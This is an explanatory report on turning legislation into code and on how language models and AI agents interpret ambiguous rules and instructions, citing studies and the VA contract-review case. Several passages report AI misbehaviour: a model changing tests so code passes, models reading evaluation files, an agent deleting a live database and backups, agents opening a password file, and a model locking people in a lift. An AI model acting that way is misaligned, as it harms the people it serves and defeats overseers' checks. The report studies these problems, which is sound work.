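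Bulles and van der Hoven (2024) report in *Doorontwikkelingen en voortschrijdend inzicht in Wetsanalyse* that teams often followed the method's steps too rigidly and didn't get the results they wanted. They now recommend modelling and testing one realistic case completely before adding the next, which exposes mistakes earlier. But the tax authority's guide advises working from common situations towards rarer ones, so a team that runs out of time will miss the unusual cases, which are often where the readings differ.

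### Co-drafting in practice

All of these methods can reveal a gap in a statute, but only a drafter working before enactment can easily close it. The best-documented recent attempt to address this during drafting is in Jersey, where the legislative drafting office has looked for ways to make the logic of the island's legislation readable by computers.

*Computer-Readable Legislation Project* (2026), from Jersey's Legislative Drafting Office, describes a free web tool for recording and reviewing interpretive choices. The drafter rewrites a provision as "if" and "then" statements in ordinary English, and a macro converts them into a simple form of L4, a programming language for law. The tool then draws a map of the conditions, and a policy officer can click each one to mark it as met or unmet, see whether the legal effect follows, and try other sets of facts. Because the website is public,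 drafters can't use it for confidential bills, which limits its value for real co-drafting. They already use another of the project's tools on live drafts to add pop-up definitions to defined terms, including terms defined in a different law.

The office has also changed how it writes ordinary English. Drafters now check what should happen when someone fails to do what they "must" do. In a demonstration program for licensing laws, a policy officer has to choose whether breaching a licence condition is a criminal offence, creates a power or duty to revoke the licence, or makes the licence expire automatically. Each consequence would need different code, so if the bill didn't specify one, a developer might end up choosing.

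Drafters can also make a rule too specific. Jersey's guidance warns them to weigh unavoidable vagueness against the risk that over-specifying a rule will have its own consequences. And co-drafting can't catch questions that nobody thinks of until someone makes a claim.

Other governments are at an earlier stage. Matthias Schmid, an official at Germany's digital ministry, listed pilot projects and training for drafters among the next steps in *Law as Code* (Schmid, 2026). The ministry has also tendered a framework contract worth up to €4 million (Bundesministerium für Digitales und Staatsmodernisierung, *RV Law as Code*, 2026). In Australia, GovCMS, the government's shared web platform, ran 14 experimental projects with 12 agencies over a year to explore turning legislation, regulation or policy into code. The projects included benefit calculators, and GovCMS is in the early stages of moving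 to production.

### Do these methods reduce errors?

There is very little evidence either way. Nobody seems to have run a trial in which some teams keep a log or work in lawyer-programmer pairs, others don't, and independent lawyers assess the results. The copyright experiment measured similarity rather than accuracy. The Dutch and Jersey accounts come from people who developed the methods and contain no error rates. Encouragingly, Jersey's office reports that one of its AI experiments revealed poor past drafting of criminal offences, which it has since improved, though this is one office's account of its own work.

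Measuring errors is difficult in principle too. *Toward Robust Legal Text Formalization into Defeasible Deontic Logic using LLMs* (2025) points out that the ideal answer key would be the authoritative interpretation, which in some jurisdictions only a court can give, and only for litigated provisions. Researchers could still count bugs, clear misreadings and choices that the team failed to flag, and a trial that did only this would be well worth running.

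For now, the case for these methods is based mostly on how past failures happened. A log with an owner for each entry might have prompted someone to reconsider the Australian cancellation rule when "must" became "may". The law students on the bankruptcy teams contributed little to the finished tools, which suggests that putting a lawyer on the team isn't enough.

### What legal status should the code have?

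Once an agency publishes its code, people will want to know whether they can rely on it. A legislature could give the code legal force. Mara could then hold the agency to the published program, and every system would apply the same test. But if the text and the code conflicted, a court would have to decide which one the legislature meant. The New Zealand Law Foundation's researchers opposed enacting code, and Jersey's drafters don't expect legislators to do it.

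A more popular proposal is an official coded version of the law without legal force. Mohun and Roberts called for governments to create an official version that computers can use. The OECD's *Consultation on the digital provision of law* (2026) suggests that states authorise such code while the text remains binding. The code would not affect how anyone interprets the law, and points that need interpretation or discretion would stay visible.

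Jersey's Legislative Drafting Office would divide the work into layers. Drafters would publish a basic version that adds nothing beyond the legislation and the principles behind it. The department in charge could add its own interpretations, and private developers could add further assumptions for their clients. The risk that a court disagrees grows with each layer. The office compares its own layer to explanatory notes, which courts can sometimes consider as evidence. In Mara's case, the drafters would just write "a month" in their version, and entry 14 would go in the department's layer.

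The Australian copyright team more modestly treats an encoding as one subjective interpretation among others. This is the most accurate description of any program that contains an interpretive choice, but it is less helpful to a claimant who wants to know what the agency will do.

These positions can be hard to separate in practice. In *Law as Code*, SPRIND, the German innovation agency that initiated the OECD consultation, presents a choice between letting AI take over and having the state determine "with binding effect" how law is to be understood and applied digitally. The second option is hard to reconcile with the idea that code doesn't affect interpretation. If every agency has to run the state's version, and that version counts a month as 30 days, that becomes the law for everyone who doesn't go to court.

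The legal scholars Mireille Hildebrandt and Laurence Diver have a similar worry. They argue that the openness of written language protects people, because anyone affected by a rule can argue for another meaning. Code fixes one meaning and applies it before anyone can dispute it. COHUBICOL, a European research project that Hildebrandt led, warns against reducing legal rules to "technical or commercial instructions for compliance".

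Supporters of publication can reply that agencies already run software that applies one fixed reading of the law. The OECD notes that authorities, service providers and vendors usually each translate the law separately, so the choices exist whether or not they are published. Publication at least lets people see and dispute them.

The reply is convincing about publication, because hiding a choice such as treating a month as 30 days protects nobody. It is weaker on official status, because a claimant may find it harder to argue against a reading that the state has approved. A single shared version would also stop people from discovering choices by noticing that two systems differ. Publishing the rejected readings with the code would help, as would letting officials and tribunals depart from the code. Even strong supporters of coded law want to keep the legal text. Schmid (2025) told a German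 conference on law and computing that without it "können wir über Recht nicht diskutieren" (we can't debate the law).

### Costs and lighter versions

The full procedure takes a lot of time. If a benefit raises 200 open questions, and a developer, an official and a lawyer each spend an hour on every one, that is 600 hours, nearly three times what the French team needed to research and rebuild the housing-benefits calculation. The number of questions and the time spent on each are guesses, but they suggest that a thorough log could take more work than the first version of the code. Someone also has to maintain the log. Jersey's project lost its dedicated funding in mid-2025 and now depends on the drafting office's own staff and volunteers.

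Few questions need a full analysis by a full team. The Belastingdienst's guide lists 15 possible roles for a Wetsanalyse team, including four kinds of lawyer, but sets a smaller minimum team for some jobs. For example, a team that replaces old software without changing its inputs or outputs can concentrate on hidden policy and on the terms and rules needed to describe it. A narrow question about what a word means mainly needs lawyers.

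The team can reasonably use the results of step 3 to decide how much more to do. If no realistic case changes, a comment in the code is enough. If the amounts are small and the agency can easily correct them, the responsible official could approve a two-line entry. The team should complete every step when a choice could refuse or stop someone's payment, affect thousands of people or remove an official's discretion.

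A team building a prototype can also record and review less, as long as the prototype isn't used as the live system. GovCMS advises agencies to start with a small piece of legislation and write down what is out of scope. The team should also list the questions it skipped, because a successful prototype may later go live.

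## When a language model encodes or applies the rule

A language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can list possible readings of a rule, draft tests and fill in a log within minutes. An agency can also have the model turn the legal text into code that people can inspect before the agency runs it on every claim. Alternatively, the agency can give the model the rule and each claimant's file and let it decide the case.

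If a model encodes Mara's rule, it would write a line such as `days_since_last_job >= 30`. An official can find that line, object to it and change it for everyone. If the model applies the rule directly, it produces an answer, perhaps with an explanation. No line of code sets the length of a month, so the model might count 30 days for Mara and use a calendar month for the next applicant.

Han, Takashima and colleagues (2026), in *Law And Order*, compared the two approaches on US income tax. They gave models the official forms and instructions and scored the results on returns that accountants had written for a separate benchmark. The table shows the share of returns with no errors.

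| Model | Works out each return itself, with web search | Writes code in one pass | Writes code, then revises it after test runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 | 66% | 95% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 64% | 52.5% | 95% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 48% | 55% | 92.5% |

Code did much better when the model could run and correct it. The test runs used a different set of worked returns. The models in the first column didn't have these, but an agency could supply similar ones.

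These results provide little evidence about interpretation. Han and colleagues chose forms and instructions partly because these require much less interpretation than statutes. The tax authority has already made most of the choices by the time a form exists.

### Where the choices enter

A prompt, the instructions a person writes for the model, can settle questions before the model reads any law. In *Reasoners or Translators?* (2026), a study of tax law, the prompt requires the model to round to the nearest dollar, assume no unstated facts and treat the supplied excerpt as complete. These conditions are sensible for an exam because they make the answers comparable. In an agency, treating the excerpt as complete would stop the model from using a definition of "month" in a neighbouring section.

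The text supplied to the model matters just as much. Digital Government Hub's *AI-Powered Rules as Code* describes four experiments on food stamps and Medicaid that researchers at Georgetown University's Beeck Center and Massive Data Institute ran in 2024 and early 2025. In one, they asked GPT-4o to fill in a template of food stamp rules for three states. Without any supplied text, it got every income and asset limit wrong. With extracts from the state manuals, it got nearly everything right. One exception was how long an approval lasts in Georgia, where the model gave an answer even though the researchers' document collection lacked the relevant passage. GPT-4o is now an old model and its scores are out of date, but a newer model can't apply a missing passage either, unless it learned the rule in training.

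The model's default reading decides any question that the prompt and the text leave open. *Know Your Limits* (2026) tested whether models could judge if a legal conclusion follows from a text. Most often, the models erred by adding an assumption and accepting a conclusion that the text had left open. Formal solvers, which reason only from explicit rules, made the opposite error and treated too many conclusions as open. The solvers' error is often more useful to an encoder because it shows where a decision is missing. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) calls the general tendency to settle on one reading "ambiguity collapse".

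The output format can also force a choice. If a developer asks for a function that returns only `True` or `False`, the program cannot refer Mara's case to an official, so the requested format changes "may" to "must" before the model writes any code.

Tests can also contain an interpretation of the rule. Suppose a test requires the program to refuse someone who last worked on 31 January and applies on 1 March. A model that had coded the period as a calendar month would fail this test, and might change it to 30 days to pass. If the model writes both the tests and the code, as in *Can Legislation Be Made Machine-Readable in PROLEG?* (2026), both can contain the same mistake. That study turned an article of the GDPR, the EU's data-protection law, into executable rules. It found that the model's simplifications and additions sometimes changed the scope of important terms, and that paraphrasing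 the law added ambiguity. It concluded that an expert has to check the result.

### What the scores measure

Most of these studies compare the model's output with one set of reference answers. A high score shows that the model's output matches the answers someone chose, but not whether the model detected an interpretive choice.

In the Beeck Center's last experiment, GPT-4o wrote code to decide who must register for work to receive food stamps in Georgia. A detailed prompt gave the best results, though the code was still only partly correct. The researchers had expected better results from having the model write a summary, then pseudocode, then Python, but the model dropped conditions along the way. For example, the pseudocode exempted every carer, although the policy exempted only people caring for a young child or someone incapacitated. The researchers judged the code by hand, without test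 cases from policy experts. Their detailed prompt asked the model to choose default values for optional inputs and explain the implications, which would make a rough interpretation log, but they didn't score the explanations.

Singhal and Breaux (2025), in *Legal Requirements Translation from Law*, had a model translate data-breach laws from 13 US states into structured Python. The code passed 89.4% of their tests, which compared it with their own annotations. It records how a law is organised and doesn't decide cases, so it can leave vague words uninterpreted. In their example from Maryland, the duty to notify people "as soon as reasonably practicable" stays in the program as text. The same example lists two grounds for delaying the notice without marking whether a company needs one or both, so a developer who builds on it would have to check the statute.

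Some scores don't measure whether the code follows the law. *Closing the Loop* (2026) cites an experiment in which 88.8% of the Catala code that GPT-4.1 wrote from French tax law was syntactically valid, but code can be syntactically valid even if it treats a month as a week.

Code that gets a perfect score can still simplify the rule. Han and colleagues print some of their generated code, including the code for the limit on deducting state and local taxes. For most taxpayers in 2025, the limit is $40,000, minus 30% of any "modified adjusted gross income" above $500,000, with a floor of $10,000. Modified adjusted gross income adds back certain foreign earnings that ordinary adjusted gross income leaves out. The generated code uses the ordinary figure, with a comment that the two are roughly the same. For someone with $490,000 of ordinary adjusted gross income and $100,000 of excluded foreign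 earnings, the limit should be $13,000, but this code would set it at $40,000. Test returns can reveal this error only if one of them includes such a person.

*Grading Executable Legal Rules Against Independent Records* shows how much a program's grade depends on who wrote the answers it is checked against. Its author, who isn't a lawyer, wrote a program to decide which Korean companies count as small or medium-sized, and compared its results with what listed companies had stated in their annual reports. One provision let companies that had qualified under the old rules keep their status until 31 March 2018. It also excluded them from the ordinary three-year grace period, but can be read as excluding them either until that date or permanently. The author chose the permanent reading. The two readings give different results for 189 of the reports, and 130 of those match the author's choice.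 This is modest support, since companies can also misread the law and no court or ministry has settled the point.

Four language models then wrote their own programs. These are the results for Gemini 3.8 Flash, the study's main model:

| What the model had | Agreement with the author's program | Agreement with the companies' reports |
|---|---|---|
| The relevant provisions, chosen by the study's software | 98.9% | 89.0% |
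| No legal text | 93.9% | 86.6% |

Supplying the law seems to add 5 points in the first column but only 2.4 in the second. Some of that difference is unavoidable, because the author's own program matches only 89.1% of the reports. A program can get part of the 98.9% score by repeating one person's answer to an open question, so that score alone would give the misleading impression that the task is nearly solved.

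The study also found a program that reached the right results for the wrong reason. Every model had to use the same inputs, one of which recorded whether a company had qualified under the old rules. The program, written without the transitional provision, used that input to give such companies the ordinary grace period. This produced the same outcomes as the provision through the 2017 reports, but the outcomes could differ after that.

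None of these studies scored whether the model noticed an open question. *From Parliamentary Rhetoric to Enacted Law* (2026) comes closer, because it asked a model, Llama 3.3, to find ambiguities in Greek laws. For 20 of the laws, it also searched for a fixed list of phrases, such as "reasonable period". A phrase list will find "reasonable" every time but would probably miss "month" and "lives with", which look clear. A model could find those too, but it might also flag hundreds of passages that no lawyer would argue about. A proper test would mix rules that have known open questions with clear rules, and count both missed questions and false alarms.

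### Nine models, ten provisions

Another approach is to look for disagreements between models, which requires no reference answers. Vernie and Grabmair (2026), in *By Their Fruits You Will Know Them*, had nine models each turn ten provisions of EU law into trees of conditions joined by "and" and "or". For each pair of trees, software searched for every combination of facts on which the two gave different answers. One of the nine models, Claude Opus 4.6, then turned selected combinations into short stories that a lawyer could judge.

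This gave 360 pairs, of which 304 had enough in common for a useful comparison. About half of those agreed in every case. Trees with similar structures were not much more likely to agree, so a reviewer who compared only structure would have missed many of the differences.

One story concerned a company selling police forces a system that infers people's race from their faces. The EU's AI Act bans such systems, with an exception that mentions both lawfully acquired biometric data and law enforcement. Four models treated law enforcement as a separate exception, which made the system legal. The other four also required the data to be lawfully acquired, which made the system illegal. Legal commentators disagree about the same clause. Comparing the models' answers revealed the ambiguity without requiring any of the models to notice it.

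Comparing models can't reveal an error that they all share. In a case about an unfair gym contract, the comparison exposed a mistake by Kimi K2.5. But Kimi and a second model, GLM-5.1, both made another mistake, about when a contract term counts as individually negotiated, and comparing them didn't reveal it. Vernie and Grabmair found it by reading the encodings.

The models were given only the article in question, without the definitions, official guidelines or court decisions a lawyer would consult, so some disagreements might disappear with more context. Newer versions of Claude Opus, GPT and Kimi have since come out.

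### A prompt that chose contracts to cancel

In February 2025, President Trump gave US agencies 30 days to review their contracts and grants. The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which runs 170 hospitals, had about 76,000 contracts. Sahil Lavingia, a software engineer with no background in government or health care, joined the review on 17 March for the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the cost-cutting body that Elon Musk then ran. ProPublica, an investigative news organisation, reported that he used AI to help write the code for a tool and finished the first version on his second day. The tool sent each contract to a language model, which labelled more than 2,000 of them "munchable", meaning the VA could cancel them.

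The prompt was in effect a coded rule, with conditions, exceptions and a result for each contract. ProPublica obtained it and asked experts to review it.

| Instruction in the prompt | What it left open | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Keep "direct patient care" and cancel anything "multiple layers removed" | whether care includes the things it depends on | the model flagged internet service for VA offices |
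| Cancel services that VA employees could easily provide | what employees had the time and skill to do | the model gave this reason in a third of cases |
| Cancel diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) work | what counts as DEI | the model flagged very few contracts for this reason |
| Keep audits and compliance reviews, but cancel "soft services" | which instruction wins | the model flagged many audit and compliance contracts |
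| Consider whether maintenance prices appear "reasonable" | what a normal price is | the model had no prices to compare |

The prompt also left "core medical" services and "necessary consultants" undefined. Some of its lists conflicted. Its instructions were to keep maintenance of critical medical equipment but cancel "healthcare technology management", which is hospitals' name for looking after medical equipment.

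The model saw only the first 10,000 characters of each document, about 2,500 words. Lavingia said he had to use an older model that the VA already had under contract. One contract covered the upkeep of ceiling lifts, which staff use to move patients. The model recorded every field as "not found" but still labelled the contract munchable, citing a lack of evidence of essential medical work. Missing information therefore counted in favour of cancelling the contract, although the list in the prompt would probably have protected it.

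Flagging the internet contracts was arguably a correct application of a bad rule, because an internet connection is several steps removed from a bedside nurse. Flagging the audits was a misreading, since the prompt expressly protected them. The model also recorded about 1,100 contracts as worth $34 million each, when some were worth as little as $35,000, an error that no reading of the rules explains. A better model would probably have avoided most misreadings and wrong values, but someone would still have had to decide what patient care includes.

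The prompt included clarifications "based on past analysis errors", and ProPublica found that all of them dealt with contracts the model had failed to flag. Lavingia thought a colleague at DOGE had probably complained that an earlier version wasn't aggressive enough.

Lavingia acknowledged the flaws and blamed a lack of time and tools. "I would never recommend someone run my code and do what it says," he told ProPublica. He said that he had passed the list to VA employees and that nobody cancelled a contract without human review. The VA's press secretary, Pete Kasperowicz, said that contracting experts and senior staff reviewed each decision several times, and called the exercise a "commonsense precedent". But people inside the VA said they couldn't see who made the final decisions. Before Lavingia arrived, staff sometimes had only 255 characters to defend a contract.

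ProPublica identified at least two dozen flagged contracts that the VA had cancelled, including one to maintain a gene-sequencing device for cancer research. This doesn't prove that the tool caused the cancellations, because the VA was ending hundreds of contracts anyway. ProPublica later reported that two senators had asked the department's inspector general to investigate.

Lavingia published a version of the script, and contractors wrote to him to find out why they had lost work or how to avoid losing it. This was more open than most of the systems described so far, but a contractor who reads "direct patient care" in the prompt still can't tell how the model will apply it. Publishing ordinary code also reveals how the rule has been interpreted, but when the rule is a prompt, the interpretation happens inside the model, separately for each contract.

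### A system that "taught itself" the rules

Ho and colleagues quote a US state agency's claim that its AI system "taught itself" all of the state's eligibility rules and cleared a massive backlog of claims in a month. They see this as a sign of how quickly understaffed agencies are adopting AI, and warn that agencies can do so without adequate safeguards.

The speed is a benefit. For much of 2020, over a third of people applying for US unemployment insurance waited more than a month for their money. But a system that misreads a rule clears a backlog just as fast as one that reads it correctly, so speed is not evidence of accuracy.

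A system that "taught itself" a rule could have done so in several ways. One that learns from policy manuals reproduces any errors in them, and one that learns from past decisions reproduces the habits of the officials and software that made them. In Australia, a system trained on the 985 unlawful cancellations would have learned that a persistent failure without an excuse must lead to cancellation, even though the statute used the word "may". In either case, the system can apply a reading of the rule that nobody at the agency chose or knows is in use.

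An agency can still find out by changing one fact at a time. For example, it could give the system several copies of Mara's file, all with an application made on 1 March in a non-leap year, and change only the date of her last shift.

| Latest last shift that passes | Reading the system seems to use |
|---|---|
| 30 January | 30 days |
| 31 January | a full calendar month |
| 1 February | the same date in the next month |
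| varies from run to run | no fixed reading |

This works only for questions that somebody thinks to ask. Ho and colleagues argue that large agencies can evaluate such systems, citing the US tax authority, which has evaluated its telephone help line for years.

### Cheap second readings

Agencies have seldom paid two people to encode the same rule, but models remove most of the cost of a second encoding. Vernie and Grabmair's experiment, including 90 encodings and all the comparisons, used about five million tokens (the word fragments that models process), which would probably cost a few hundred dollars at most at commercial prices. A team could have several models encode a rule overnight, then spend the next morning reviewing the cases where the encodings give different results.

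Agreement between runs of one model is harder to interpret. If three encoders each had an independent one-in-ten chance of misreading a clause, all three would misread it only once in a thousand times. But runs of one model aren't independent. In the Korean study, the three programs that a model wrote from the same material were often nearly identical. If a model always takes "month" to mean 30 days, a hundred runs will all use that reading, and the team will learn nothing about the other two.

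*Closing the Loop* mentions that researchers outside law have reached 99% soundness by cross-checking several formalisations of the same text. This suggests that cross-checking can catch slips, but a legal clause can have two defensible readings, and models that agree may all have missed one of them. Using models from different companies helps, although these can also share a mistake, as Kimi and GLM did.

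The encoders also have to work separately. The Korean study discarded a first round of results after the names of evaluation files turned up in 33 of 78 logs. In a later run on German hospital rules, one model's answer included speculation about "the benchmark author's reference code". An agency that lets a model work in a folder containing the first encoding may get back a copy of that encoding and mistake it for confirmation.

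Models can also help with the other steps. *LLM-Assisted Formalization Enables Deterministic Detection of Statutory Inconsistency* (2025) found them useful for suggesting test scenarios and edge cases, even though the code they drafted from the US tax statute had many errors. A developer could ask for every defensible reading of Mara's rule, a program for each, and a list of applicants whose results differ between programs. A lawyer could then strike out the readings that no court would accept and add any that the model missed. This would use the lawyer's time better than starting from a blank page, but the lawyer may stop looking for other readings once they have a list. Asking the lawyer to write down a few readings before seeing the model's would reduce that risk.

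The model can also draft the log entry, including the best argument against the chosen reading, but the official should write the "reason" field, even if it is only one sentence. A model can write a plausible reason for any of the three kinds of month, and a busy official may approve it without considering the question, in which case the log would record a deliberate choice that nobody made.

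## How AI systems interpret ambiguous instructions

Most instructions that people give AI systems are requests such as emailing customers who pay late or speeding up a database query, rather than laws or policies. As in encoding a statute, a *principal* (the person or organisation being acted for) leaves a question open, and whoever carries out the instruction has to settle it. An *AI agent*, a language model that can use tools such as email or a command line, often settles it by acting.

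Principals leave these gaps partly because they can't see them. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) points out that people often leave out what seems obvious to them, even when the request has several reasonable interpretations. Suppose the shop owner types:

> Send a reminder to customers who haven't paid for a month.

The accounts show 40 customers whose invoices are more than a month overdue. Another 25 have paid nothing for a month, but their invoices aren't due yet. The agent has four basic options.

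| Option | What the agent does | What the owner knows afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Guess silently | emails all 65 and reports that it sent the reminders | nothing, until a customer complains |
| Guess and say so | emails the 40, and reports that it left out 25 whose invoices aren't due | which reading it used, and whom to add |
| Ask | asks whether to include the 25, and waits | that the instruction had two readings |
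| Stop | sends nothing and reports that the instruction is unclear | that the job isn't done |

The agent can also combine these by drafting all 65 emails, which commits the owner to nothing, and asking before it sends any. If it has to guess, emailing the 40 is safer than emailing all 65, because the owner can email the other 25 later but can't recall an email.

### When a question is worth asking

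A simple rule compares the cost of a question with the expected cost of a mistake:

```
ask if p × C > A

p = the chance that the guess is wrong
C = the cost of a wrong guess
A = the cost of asking
```

Suppose the agent is inclined to email all 65, but there is a one-in-five chance that the owner meant only the 40. If the agent is wrong, she will spend two hours apologizing for the mistaken reminders, so the expected loss from guessing is 0.2 × 120, or 24 minutes. Answering a question would take her two minutes, so the agent should ask. With these figures, it should ask whenever the chance of a mistake is above 2/120, or about 1.7%. If she had wanted only a list on her screen, a wrong guess might take three minutes to fix. The expected loss would then be 0.6 minutes, so the agent should produce the list and mention its assumption.

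The rule fails if the agent doesn't notice the second reading. The agent then in effect sets *p* at zero, and multiplying zero by two hours, or by any larger stake, still gives zero, so the agent won't ask.

The other two quantities are also hard to estimate. The owner may know that one of the 25 is about to place a large order, while the agent sees only an unpaid invoice. Some of the harm falls on the customers, who have no say in whether the agent asks. An early mistake can also spoil later work. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) gave coding agents chains of twenty requests taken from the histories of real projects. Agents that could handle most of the requests individually completed only about half of the chains, mainly because they built on mistakes they hadn't noticed.

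Questions also become less useful as they multiply. Thirty questions might each be worth asking, but an owner who receives all thirty will probably stop reading them. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites a figure from Anthropic that users of its coding agent approve 93% of the permission requests they see. Perhaps 93% of the requests deserved approval, but people who nearly always click "yes" are unlikely to be checking carefully.

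### How often agents ask

A model can recognise an ambiguity and still not mention it. In *Knowing but Not Showing*, Su and Cardie (2026) gave ten models ambiguous and clear questions. When asked whether each question was ambiguous, most models identified 60% to 80% of the ambiguous ones. When simply given the questions to answer, no model asked for clarification in more than about 5% of its answers to the ambiguous ones. The gap between recognising ambiguity and asking about it is probably smaller than these figures suggest, because the models also called many clear questions ambiguous. The models tested, such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5, are now old.

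Newer agents ask more questions, though still not often. In *PersonaCUABench* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2026), a model played 44 users who restated 74 web tasks in their own words and often left out requirements. On tasks that involved finding information, GPT-6 Astra asked a question in 23.0% of runs and Claude Opus 5.5 in 11.8%. The other seven models asked in 5% or less. Across all nine models, average task completion was 36% lower than with the original, complete instructions.

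Asking more questions wouldn't necessarily have fixed this. Only 24% of the agents' 609 questions were about something the user had left out, and forcing GPT-6 Astra to ask a question did not make up the loss. The completion score also somewhat understates the agents' performance. In 11.2% of the cases that lost points, the agent had stopped because the user wanted it to, for example before sending an offer, but the automatic check counted that as a failure.

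In *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026) studied whether agents disclose their assumptions. They removed details from research questions, gave the edited questions to three agents that search the web and write long reports, and sorted the responses into three groups. The ranges below cover different agents, question sets and kinds of missing detail.

| Response | Share of runs |
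|---|---|
| Asked the user | 0% to 18.1% |
| Stated an assumption and went ahead | 2.6% to 53.3% |
| Showed no sign of noticing | 46.7% to 97.4% |

One question was about using inhaled tranexamic acid to control bleeding after tonsil surgery. When the researchers removed the mention of surgery, the agent wrote mostly about patients who cough up blood, and its score against the original question fell from 0.83 to 0.42. Overall, missing details did not significantly change how well the cited sources supported the agents' claims, so checking the references would not reveal that a report had answered a different question.

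Reports that stated an assumption often lost more quality than those in which the agent noticed no gap in the instructions. Agents probably notice the largest gaps, which are also the hardest to fill correctly, so this difference doesn't show that disclosure is harmful. Disclosure at least lets the reader correct the assumption.

Agents' performance also depends on what kind of information is missing. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested five models in four *harnesses*, the software that gives a model its tools and runs it step by step. It used 48 computer tasks, with complete instructions and with six kinds of gap. With complete instructions, the agents finished 77.0% of runs and kept to the task's restrictions in 98.7%. The table shows the results when one kind of information was missing altogether.

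| Missing information | Asked a question | Finished the task | Kept to the restrictions | Did both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The goal | 31.8% | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% |
| Context, such as which data source to use | 15.6% | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% |
| The restrictions | 4.9% | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0% |

A missing goal is easy to notice, but when instructions leave out a restriction, the task still looks complete, so the agent carries on and finishes as often as it does when the restriction is stated. People who turn rules into code have the same problem with "a month", because nothing in the wording suggests that they need to choose an interpretation.

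The 4.7% measures obedience to rules the agents had not received. In one task, agents that only had to create a storage area also read a file of master passwords. Most employees would know not to open that file even without a written rule, but other restrictions in the test may be harder to guess. Finishing rates were also low when the goal was missing, partly because nobody answered the agents' questions. Huang and colleagues estimate that complete answers would have raised the share that both finished the task and obeyed the restrictions from 12.5% to 36.6% when the goal was missing, but only from 0% to 3.2% when the restrictions were missing.

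If agents followed the rule above, they would ask more often when a mistake could do more damage. Ji and colleagues tested this with 69 tasks involved in running live software, such as deleting old files or restarting a service, each worded in 32 ways. Agents went ahead in 65.5% of runs when the instruction described a contained system, and in 64.0% when it described a shared or live one. Results depended far more on how clearly the instruction identified its target. Of the runs in which the agent acted, 67.9% were correct and went no further than necessary when the instruction named the exact object, compared with 8.6% when the wording was vaguest.

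Agents asked in 1.7% to 44.5% of runs, depending on the model and its harness. Codex-5.1-mini asked in 31.8% of runs in its maker's own harness and 10.5% in another. Across the five combinations of model and harness, agents changed the wrong thing or went too far in 27.0% to 46.3% of all runs. The paper's abstract gives a higher range, 55.8% to 67.8%, because it covers only runs in which the agent acted. These were mostly small or older models working without human approval, so the rates are a poor guide to the best current agents. The risk also exists outside experiments. Ji and colleagues mention a 2026 incident at PocketOS, whose system car-rental businesses relied on. An agent meant to work in a test environment reportedly deleted the company's live database and its backups.

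Developers can train agents to ask for clarification when instructions are vague. The system in *CLEAT* (2026) asked about 85.6% of vague instructions in one test. When clear instructions were included as well, it correctly decided whether to ask in 83.95% of cases. *Referential ambiguity and clarification requests* (2025) found that people working together on a task rarely asked directly about ambiguous wording and preferred to act on an assumption, while language models sometimes did ask.

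### What developers tell their models to do

OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains the document that sets out how the company intends its models to behave. When instructions conflict, the model should give priority to the letter and spirit of those with higher authority. When an instruction leaves out details, the model should fill them in while carefully controlling side effects in the real world. The October 2025 version of the Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025) gives the example of an assistant that deletes all the files when a user says "clean up my desktop". To avoid this, the model should consider which actions depend on assumptions about what the user wants, and ask clarifying questions "as appropriate".

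Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, asks Claude to interpret instructions neither too literally nor too liberally, and to pay attention to underlying goals and unstated standards. An agent that reads instructions too literally might send the shop's reminder to someone who had phoned that morning to arrange payment, while one that reads them too liberally might add a late fee. Because waiting for an answer wastes time on long tasks, the constitution suggests that Claude keep working while finding a way to ask a person, or while making its choices clear and reversible. It advises particular caution just before a destructive action.

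The two documents give similar advice on when to act and when to ask. OpenAI's explanation focuses more on which instruction has authority, and Anthropic's focuses more on judging what a person would want. Both leave the model to decide when a question is worth asking, so neither helps much if the model hasn't noticed that an instruction is ambiguous.

The guidance also needs interpreting, because "as appropriate" and "too liberally" are as vague as "reasonable notice". Under Anthropic's constitution, Claude should resolve unclear passages in the document by choosing the reading that makes it most coherent as a whole. Lawyers have long argued about whether such methods lead readers to the same interpretation, and researchers have now tested some of them on language models.

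### Measuring disagreement over written principles

He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025) open *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* with a demonstration in which GPT-4 played a robot operating a lift under Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics. The first law forbids letting a human come to harm through inaction. A passenger told the model that the city was in lockdown because of a deadly virus. When a couple insisted on going to the lobby, the model decided to lock them in the lift for their own safety. The first law doesn't specify whether preventing a possible infection justifies imprisoning people, so the model had to choose an interpretation.

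To measure how common such openings are, He and colleagues adapted 56 rules from Anthropic's earlier constitution of May 2023, a list of short principles. They took real conversations between people and chatbots and asked five models to judge whether each response complied with each rule. They measured disagreement by *entropy*, which is zero when the models all agree and one when they split evenly. A four-to-one split scores about 0.72 and a three-to-two split about 0.97.

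For 20 of the 56 rules, at least one judge disagreed with the others in more than half of the conversations. For two of those rules, this happened in more than 85% of conversations. One required responses to "clearly recognize" a right to universal equality and fair treatment, and the other required them to show a desire solely for humanity's benefit. Some of this disagreement is probably about whether the rule applies. A judge that reads the equality rule strictly would fail a good answer about fixing a bicycle because it never mentions equality, while another would pass it because it contains nothing unfair.

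He and colleagues then tried two remedies borrowed from law. The first was to prescribe an interpretive method, as courts do when they follow established principles for reading statutes. They tested twelve methods, such as reading a rule narrowly by its words or broadly by its purpose, on the five rules with the most disagreement. In each test, all five judges used the same method. For every rule, the judges disagreed the most, or nearly the most, when no method was prescribed. Many methods reduced disagreement on a rule against making unsupported assumptions about the user, but only a few did so on the rule about humanity's benefit.

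The second remedy was to rewrite the rule, as a legislature or agency might. A model proposed new wordings, and the researchers kept those that reduced disagreement. The scores in this test measure disagreement among the twelve methods when a single judge model applied each in turn. An average score of 0.41 is about what an eleven-to-one split every time would produce.

| Original rule (shortened) | Score | Revised rule (shortened) | Score |
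|---|---|---|---|
| discourage and oppose torture | 0.265 | not promote or condone torture | 0.027 |
| respect everyone's privacy | 0.345 | not infringe upon anyone's privacy | 0.096 |
| minimise overall threats to humanity | 0.413 | prioritise actions that reduce global risks | 0.033 |

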